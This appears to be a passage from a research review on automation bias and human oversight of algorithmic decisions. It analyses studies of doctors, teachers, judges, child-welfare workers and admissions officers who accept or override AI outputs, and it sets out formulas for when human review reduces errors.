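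Checking and correcting outputs also takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to compare carbon emission figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, with tables from company reports. Half of the workers, chosen at random, had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures than the other workers did but rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). The extra work apparently made people less willing to reject any figure, right or wrong.

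Whether workers caught a mistake depended far more on the kind of mistake than on the typing. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes they could recognise only by applying the reporting rules. Officials who review benefit decisions probably see many mistakes of this last kind. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, though it may have been too small.

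An output can influence even someone who examines the case properly, because it serves as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Researchers measure this by the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 29%, the weight is 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45. She has rejected the AI's figure but still moved nearly halfway towards it. If treatment depends on whether the share exceeds 25%, her estimate has crossed the threshold.

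In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In a statistical model of the final answers, the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Giving the AI this much weight can be reasonable, because someone with an independent adviser who is about as accurate as they are should move roughly halfway towards the advice. People usually move only about 30% of the way. Worryingly, the experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, though by less.

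### Whether the word "AI" adds authority

People may also defer because they think the system knows more than they do. To test this, researchers have to keep the output the same and change only its supposed source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a pupil's work, a list of which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the proposal was three points too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was three points too lenient. The researchers attributed the proposal at random to a colleague or an AI system, and measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the right one.

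| Proposed grade | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points from the right grade | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

For harsh proposals, the difference between the two labels grew to 0.30 points after the researchers adjusted for the teachers' characteristics. This is the 22% increase the press reported. For lenient proposals, the researchers could not distinguish the difference from chance.

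Teachers in every group stayed far from the right grade. When a harsh proposal came from a human colleague, they left an average of 46% of the three-point error in place, compared with 53% when it came from an AI. The word "AI" therefore modestly increased an error that was already large. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from anchoring, because no group graded the work without a proposal. Some teachers may have disagreed that each answer deserved two points.

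Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted statistically for about 73% of the harsh effect, but teachers gave those ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's finding that teachers, on average, rated the AI as less able than the human colleague even when the grade was harsh, though by a smaller margin than when it was lenient.

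In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou stressed that the effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers. The paper's claim is more cautious because the margins of error for some of these groups overlap.

Trust in the machine is only one reason people change their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). When they changed the category they had assigned, they cited a finding they had overlooked about as often as greater trust in the AI than in themselves. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust in the AI. Looking again and finding something is a good use of the system,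 but a reviewer who only feels surer has gained no evidence from the image.

### The personal risk of disagreeing

A caseworker who follows a wrong flag can blame the system and the managers who bought it, but one who overrides a correct flag has no one else to blame. People also tend to blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, and accepting an output can feel like inaction. Both tendencies should make a cautious employee reluctant to override the system.

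The evidence for this step comes mostly from workplaces. Local managers in Poland discouraged advisers from overriding the profiling of job seekers, and the Australian health department planned to monitor who pressed the override button. Participants in experiments don't risk their jobs by disagreeing, and none of the experiments described here varied the penalty for doing so.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* explains more than most studies about why people accept wrong outputs, because its simulation recorded how trainee radiologists classified breast images separately from what they recommended for the patient. The trainees did both after seeing a wrong risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the recommendation to follow the estimate. The opposite combination, a wrong classification with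 the right recommendation, occurred in 4.3%. The difference might arise because trainees worried about being responsible for a patient, or because a risk estimate bears more directly on treatment than on how to classify an image.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Some of the highest rates come from an experiment on mammograms that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category each time. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists chose the right category:

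| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did considerably better, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures are not estimates of error rates in hospitals, because the researchers made up the suggestions. They also compared accuracy under wrong suggestions with accuracy under correct ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the drop in accuracy reflects the help that correct suggestions gave.

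*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares the same readers with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The exact numbers mean little with so few readers in each group, but the drop was larger for less experienced readers, as in the mammogram experiment.

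*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors who have learned how AI goes wrong still accept its errors. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. One randomly chosen group was offered error-free advice, and the other was offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

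The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Training in AI therefore did not fully protect these doctors from flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group without advice, so the 14 points combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong advice lowered their accuracy below its unaided level.

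Doctors also accept wrong outputs in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians corrected most of the wrong diagnoses but accepted a quarter of them, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of the cases.

### People who reject good advice

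The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject correct algorithmic advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Rejecting good advice can be as harmful as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

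Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers counted how often participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against a guide.

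Cadets accepted wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of the trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Rejecting correct advice appeared much more common, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. At face value, both groups were far more inclined to distrust the AI than to accept its errors.

The rejection figures are probably much too high, because they seem to include people who agreed with the AI from the start. The paper describes counting only advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals don't fit that description. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, which gives about 524 AI trials. The paper reports 516, so it apparently counted nearly all of them. About half, or 258, would have carried correct advice, and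 the researchers recorded 229 rejections, which would mean cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, most of them already had the right answer and had no reason to switch, since cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice.

The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. The comparison between cadets and the public is more reliable because the researchers counted both groups in the same way. But the public averaged only 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice on it. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores. West Point's training might explain it, but the cadets also took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and training was not assigned at random.

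Rosbach and colleagues also found a low rate among their pathologists. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a certain genetic test. In 38 of 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the right answer after seeing a correct AI estimate.

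Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes give different answers, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often. On the other hand, the 7% is a share of all the estimates, and this error could occur only where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. The share would be higher among those estimates.

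*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's text wholesale. This is weaker evidence about automation bias, because the notes could also be similar if the chatbot and the doctors mostly agreed, and the comparison did not single out the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

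### One reviewer, four different rates

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Working alone, she would have judged 15 of those 20 cases correctly and 5 incorrectly. She follows the wrong output in 6 of the 15, and also in the 5 that she would have got wrong anyway. Researchers could describe her performance in at least four ways:

| What the researchers count | Calculation | Rate |
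|---|---|---|
| Right judgements turned wrong, out of all outputs | 6 ÷ 100 | 6% |
| Right judgements turned wrong, out of wrong outputs | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |
| Right judgements turned wrong, out of wrong outputs on cases she would have judged correctly | 6 ÷ 15 | 40% |
| Wrong final answers, out of wrong outputs | 11 ÷ 20 | 55% |

The pathologists' 7% is a rate of the first kind, and so, roughly, is the cadets' 3.9%. The inexperienced radiologists' 80% failure rate with wrong suggestions is of the last kind, so comparing it directly with the other two greatly exaggerates the difference between the groups. The last rate matters most to someone whom a system has wrongly flagged, because it is 100% minus the catch rate.

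The brain scan readers all did the same task under the same measure, but the inexperienced ones changed their readings and the very experienced ones did not, so differences in measurement do not explain everything.

### What makes over-reliance more likely

The difficulty of checking an output is among the best predictors of whether people will accept it when it is wrong. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught most misspelt figures but missed most mistakes that required an understanding of the rules. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same relationship in medicine, where users defer more when outputs are harder to confirm independently. But people also accept wrong outputs that are easy to check, as the Greek teachers did with a list of right and wrong answers in front of them.

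Skill at the task also protects people, at least when they examine the case, because they can see that the AI is wrong. Experienced readers resisted wrong outputs better in both radiology experiments, and more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts are vulnerable too, but their evidence comes largely from monitoring work, where the problem is inattention and expertise is little help to a pilot who isn't looking.

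General knowledge of AI seems a poor substitute for skill at the task. In Kahn and colleagues' model, background in AI did not predict whether people followed wrong advice, and Qazi's doctors made mistakes despite their course. A reviewer's confidence is also a poor test of whether she has checked the output. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it did not, and their confidence did not follow the system's accuracy.

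The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The pathologists switched to a wrong estimate equally often with and without the countdown (19 of 280 each time), but those estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown (0.48, against 0.41 without it). Other researchers have found that people rely less on automation under time pressure, and a countdown on one image does not closely reproduce the pressure of a caseworker's full queue.

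Attitudes matter in some settings. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers who were more sceptical of AI caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, but they also overrode more correct figures. Fewer than half of the workers completed the attitude survey. The researchers also did not assign scepticism at random, so telling people to distrust a system might not have the same effect. The Greek teachers were sceptical on average but still deferred to harsh grades.

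People do not always trust machines too much. In the experiments that varied only the label, calling the adviser an AI made little difference or had an effect in one direction only. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and in 6.1% with human advice. The public also switched slightly more often for an AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. Cadets responded much more to how the adviser's testing and training were described, switching in 8.5% of trials when it was extensive and in 4.6% when it was still under way. Teachers left large errors in place when they thought a colleague had made them. An office that replaced its algorithm with a human adviser would still face the risk that nobody checks the advice.

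## When human review reduces errors and when it adds them

Human review reduces errors when reviewers override more wrong outputs than right ones. That depends on how often they override each kind and on how many outputs are wrong in the first place. A reviewer who checks the algorithm's advice and feels free to reject it can therefore still add more errors than they remove.

### The condition for fewer errors

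For a yes-or-no decision, such as paying or refusing a claim, the result depends on three rates. The error rate (e) is the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate (c) is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and the false override rate (f) is the share of right outputs that they override. With only two possible results, overriding a wrong output always makes it right, and overriding a right one always makes it wrong. Per case reviewed, then, reviewers remove c × e errors and add f × (1 − e). Review lowers the number of errors only if:

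c × e > f × (1 − e)

In the earlier benefit office example, the system gets 525 of 10,000 claims wrong: it flags 475 eligible claims and misses 50 ineligible ones. Suppose the office's reviewers have a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 3%. If they review every claim, they fix 210 errors but add about 284 by overriding 3% of the 9,475 correct outputs. If they review only the 925 flagged claims, they fix 190 errors and add about 14.

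| | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 525 | |
| Review of every claim | 210 | 284 | 599 | 2.2% |
| Review of flagged claims | 190 | 14 | 349 | 42% |

The last column gives the false override rate at which review would fix as many errors as it adds. The reviewers are equally good in both cases, but 51% of the flagged outputs are wrong, compared with 5% of all outputs. Nearly all the errors added by reviewing everything come from the 9,075 unflagged claims, where the reviewers fix 20 errors and add 271. In practice they would probably override unflagged claims less readily than flagged ones, but their false override rate there would have to fall below about 0.2% for review to fix more errors than it added.

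Review can reduce errors even if the reviewers have no skill. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to override each of the 925 flags would fix about 238 errors and add 225, leaving slightly fewer errors overall. If a reviewer's overrides are unrelated to whether the output is right, their catch rate equals their false override rate, and they reduce errors whenever more than half of the outputs are wrong.

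### Errors that do unequal harm

Counting errors treats refusing an eligible claimant as no worse than paying an ineligible one. An office that disagrees can weight each error by its harm. When reviewers look only at flags, each catch prevents a wrong refusal and each false override causes a wrong payment, so review reduces total harm if:

c × e × harm of a wrong refusal > f × (1 − e) × harm of a wrong payment

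Here, e is the error rate among the flags. In the example, review prevents 190 wrong refusals and causes about 14 wrong payments. Review is worth having unless a wrong payment does more than about 14 times the harm of a wrong refusal.

When the office reviews every claim, reviewers can also refuse people whom the system would have paid. They still prevent 190 wrong refusals, but they cause about 271 new ones. They stop 20 wrong payments and cause about 14. Compared with no review, about 81 more eligible people lose their benefit, while the office makes only six or seven fewer wrong payments. Reviewing every claim is preferable only if one considers a wrong payment more than 12 times as harmful as a wrong refusal.

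How much weight to give each kind of error is a value judgement, and it differs between services. Someone who screens reports of child abuse may reasonably think it far worse to miss a child in danger than to investigate a family without cause. In that setting, a reviewer who wrongly clears a flag does much more harm than one who wrongly lets it stand.

### Why accurate algorithms are harder to improve by review

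The condition can also be written as a limit on the false override rate:

f < c × e ÷ (1 − e)

If the catch rate stays at 40%, the limit falls quickly as the algorithm improves:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Highest tolerable f |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 5.25% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% |

If 1% of outputs are wrong, review reduces errors only if reviewers wrongly change fewer than about one in 250 of the correct outputs. Reviewers are also likely to catch a smaller share of the errors than they would if errors were more common, since people check less when a system is usually right. Even perfect reviewers could remove only 100 errors from 10,000 decisions, and the office would have to pay for all 10,000 reviews.

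This argument concerns accuracy alone. An office may still want a person to examine each case so that someone can give reasons, or so that staff notice when the error rate starts to rise. An algorithm with a low average error rate can also be wrong often in one group of cases. Reviewing that group may reduce errors even if reviewing every case does not, as with the flags in the example.

### People and AI deciding together

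When the right answers are known, researchers can compare how well a person and an AI perform together with how well each performs alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, where a value of 0.5 means that one group scored half a standard deviation higher than the other.

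People working with an AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). An office that could lawfully let the algorithm decide needs to know whether adding a person improves on the algorithm. That depended on who was better at the task. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

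One team in the collection ran several tasks with the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI got 27% of the answers wrong in each task. In the bird task, the error rate fell to 10% when people worked with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes (63%), and more if they also changed some right answers to wrong ones. In the hotel review task, where people alone did little better than guessing, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves or the AI. This would explain both results, but their data do not test it directly.

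In the experiments, giving a human the final say tended to lower accuracy on tasks the algorithm did better than people. If the same holds in offices, human review could add errors in the tasks for which employers have most reason to buy an algorithm. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is not enough to judge any particular case. Adding explanations or confidence levels to the AI's output made no significant difference.

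Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with the AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, so more than 90% of them cannot be used to tell whether the person improved on the AI.

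AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which many public offices use. The agreement with the earlier analysis is still some evidence for the result, because the two analyses used almost entirely different studies. The new analysis also found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output, and that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments that offered explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

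### Monitors who leave the worst errors alone

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, studied which outputs people choose to change. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict American pupils' percentile ranks in a maths test. For each pupil, participants saw nine facts, such as family economic status and favourite subject, and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. For one randomly chosen group, the recommendation automatically counted as the answer, while the other group could adjust it.

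Recommendations that stood unchanged missed the pupil's true rank by an average of 17.4 percentiles, compared with 18.0 in the group that could adjust them. Participants changed 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the better ones. When they changed a recommendation, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was smaller.

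The loss of accuracy is slight, but the pattern of changes is a problem for anyone who hopes reviewers will catch the worst errors. The likely explanation is that participants had only the nine facts the model had already used. A recommendation is badly wrong when a pupil did much better or worse than those facts suggest, and nothing on the screen showed which pupils these were. A teacher who knew the pupils might have done better. Participants also received no feedback on their predictions, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

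Being able to adjust the recommendation also made people more likely to choose the algorithm over an equally accurate human adviser (about 73% of choices, up from 66%). Where staff would otherwise refuse to use a good system, this willingness might justify a small loss in accuracy. But people who could adjust the predictions also felt more confident in them, even though the predictions were slightly worse.

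### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Sele and Chugunova could score every prediction because all the pupils had taken the test. Organisations often can't do this, because some decisions prevent them from learning the outcome. A judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether he would have returned to court. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the borrower would have repaid it, and a child-welfare agency that doesn't open an investigation seldom learns what it would have found.

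Some overrides are easier to judge than others. If an algorithm recommends jail and the judge releases the defendant, his later conduct shows whether the override was right. If the algorithm recommends release and the judge jails him, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. Court records alone are therefore not enough to work out the catch rate and false override rate.

Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants, and a judge jails 20 of them. Of the 80 she releases, 8 commit misconduct, which here means missing a court date or being arrested again. The algorithm's misconduct rate would have been 8% if all 20 jailed defendants would have behaved well, and 28% if all of them would have misbehaved. Assuming that they would have misbehaved at the same 10% rate as the released defendants presupposes that the judge cannot tell risky defendants from safe ones, which is what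 the comparison is supposed to test.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) faced this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Under best-case and worst-case assumptions, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have done worse than the algorithm. To narrow this range, they used the court's near-random assignment of similar defendants to different judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York.

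Their method starts with all defendants at or below a certain risk score. Suppose one judge releases 80% of this group, and 10% of those she releases commit misconduct, while another judge releases 90%, and 11% of those she releases do. If the trend continues, a judge who released everybody would see a misconduct rate of 12%. This estimate covers the whole group, including the people real judges jailed. The researchers repeated the calculation for many risk scores. For each judge, they found the score at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as the judge did, and compared the two misconduct rates.

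The shares have to match because a strict judge could have less misconduct among released defendants by releasing only the safest ones. The main risk in the method is that the trend may not continue to 100%. Many judges already released most defendants with low scores, so the extrapolation is short.

### Judges who override a risk score

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

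The better and weaker judges overrode recommendations about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded risk factors. They had similar political affiliations and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues think the judges' performance differed because of how they used information the algorithm did not have. The report on each defendant contained a lot of such information, such as whether he was homeless or showed signs of mental illness.

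To test this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions using only the facts available to the original one. The better judges outperformed this imitation, so something outside those facts probably helped them. The weaker judges did worse than the imitation, which suggests that the extra information made their decisions more erratic. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors noted by court staff. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after handling the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

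In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money. These explanations are more tentative than the main result because nobody assigned the judges different information.

A court could not simply reserve overrides for its best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. The estimate for the whole group is still informative. The judges generally made their decisions from the written report, before a video hearing that usually lasted under five minutes. Judges who questioned the defendant before deciding might have more to add.

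### Child-welfare workers with wrong scores

Overrides look more useful in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a system has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the people involved. If the system predicts a high enough risk that a child will be placed outside the home, it labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

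A technical fault turned some of the system's inputs into zeros, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports. Workers called for an investigation in 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, but in only 57% of those that should not have had the label.

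Hotline workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests the hotline workers had recognised real risk.

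The workers could still hear the call and look up the family in the county's database, which held correct versions of the records the fault had distorted. They had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both facts important, but a study of past decisions cannot establish how much each contributed.

The results for the mandatory label are less impressive when correct labels that were overridden are also counted. Workers dropped 43% of the mistaken labels, but they dropped 34% of all labels, so they must have overridden many correct ones too. The overrides would have fixed as many labels as they spoiled only if about 40% of the labels had been mistaken. The true share was probably lower, because the displayed scores were mostly right or nearly right. Measured against the recalculated label, the overrides may therefore have added more errors than they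 removed.

That measure is harsh, because a correct score does not prove that a family needs an investigation. The county did not expect workers to follow the score every time, and a worker might sensibly drop a high-risk case if somebody had investigated the family recently. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the dropped cases. The study therefore gives good evidence that workers with access to other information can notice wrong scores, but weaker evidence that their overrides improved decisions overall.

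### Admissions officers and a score chosen at random

Some decisions have no right answer even in hindsight. Nobody can establish which applicants a selective university should have admitted, because the university weighs academic promise against several other aims. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) therefore asked instead whether an arbitrary difference in a score changed the decision.

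The researchers trained two models to predict admission to an American university, one on a single year of past applicants and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate but placed 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 real applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Showing officers the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's probability of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. But the data are also compatible with an effect of about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter, because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants.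 The experiment rules out the possibility that officers simply followed the score, but the score may have had a modest influence.

The study also cannot distinguish officers who ignored the score from officers who used it but gave little weight to small differences. An officer who ignores a score avoids its errors but gains nothing from it when it is right. The university presented the score only as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no recommendation or threshold, so reviewers may well behave differently when a system flags a person for refusal.

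### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

Overrides are most likely to help when the reviewer has relevant information that the algorithm lacks. The Swiss participants had no such information, while the Allegheny workers had the call and the correct records. But extra information is not enough. The judges had it too, and most still did worse than the algorithm.

Research in other fields has found similar results. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. In another study, most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more. In a study of radiologists, an algorithm's predictions improved decisions on average only when the radiologists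 also had contextual information about the patient.

Requiring reviewers to name the fact the algorithm missed would discourage overrides that merely weigh the same facts differently. It would not stop all bad overrides, because a weaker judge could have named the out-of-state address. Somebody also has to check whether the facts reviewers cite predict the outcome.

A total count of errors can hide a change in who is harmed by them. Lee and colleagues cite another study of Allegheny County, in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children faced investigation. Workers' judgement narrowed that gap to 9%. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges set harsher bail conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

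An override can also be right without correcting a prediction. Judges in Virginia gave young offenders lighter sentences despite their high risk scores, according to research that Lee and colleagues describe. If the judges agreed that these offenders were likely to reoffend but thought their youth made them less blameworthy, more accurate scores would not have changed the judges' minds. Judging overrides by risk alone is reasonable for the bail judges, because the law told them to consider only misconduct, but a sentencing court may weigh other aims.

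### Why the two rates change

A reviewer who becomes more willing to override will usually raise both the catch rate and the false override rate. Suppose the benefit office urges its reviewers to override more often, and their catch rate rises from 40% to 60% while their false override rate rises from 3% to 10%. If they review only the flags, they now fix 285 errors and add 45, which is better than before. If they review every claim, they fix 315 but add about 948.

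Incentives also affect how often people override an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behaviour. Misconduct rates barely changed, so the public scrutiny that made judges override less did not noticeably improve their decisions.

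The recommendation itself can make one decision less risky for the person making it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is for the judge, who can presumably point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

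Experience with a system also changes how often reviewers catch errors and how often they wrongly change correct outputs. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 had dealt with this effect. They describe three ways reviewers may change. Some come to accept more outputs without checking, which lowers both rates. Others tire of constant alerts and start dismissing them, whether right or wrong. Reviewers may also learn when the system is reliable, and then catch more errors and wrongly change fewer correct outputs.

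In many trials, a doctor sees the algorithm's output for a randomly chosen subset of patients. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give a biased estimate, because what the doctor has seen for earlier patients may affect how she treats later ones, with or without the output. They propose having some participants start using the system at different times and others stop at different times. Researchers could then separate the effect of first seeing the system from the effect of getting used to it, and measure how well people work after losing it.

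Reviewers need to be able to judge a case themselves, so it matters how well they do so when the system is taken away. The Allegheny workers had practised without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the score was introduced would notice wrong scores as often. Their data end in December 2017, which is too early to tell.

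## How to set up review so that a person can correct a case

The Allegheny hotline workers who noticed wrong scores were allowed to depart from them, knew the job, and could hear the call and look up the county's records. Reviewers need all of this, and enough time to use it. An organisation should measure each condition separately, because a failure in one can cancel out the rest. For example, a reviewer who has an hour for every case still can't correct any of them without the power to change the result.

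### Authority to change the result

Reviewers have authority if they can change the result themselves and are not penalized for doing so. An office can check whether their changes take effect by following a few overrides through to the letter the applicant receives. Penalties are harder to detect, but the office can count how many overrides managers reverse, compare override rates between teams with similar cases, and ask staff anonymously what happened the last time they disagreed with the system. If one of these teams overrides 20% of its flags and another almost none, the difference is more likely to come from the managers than from the flags.

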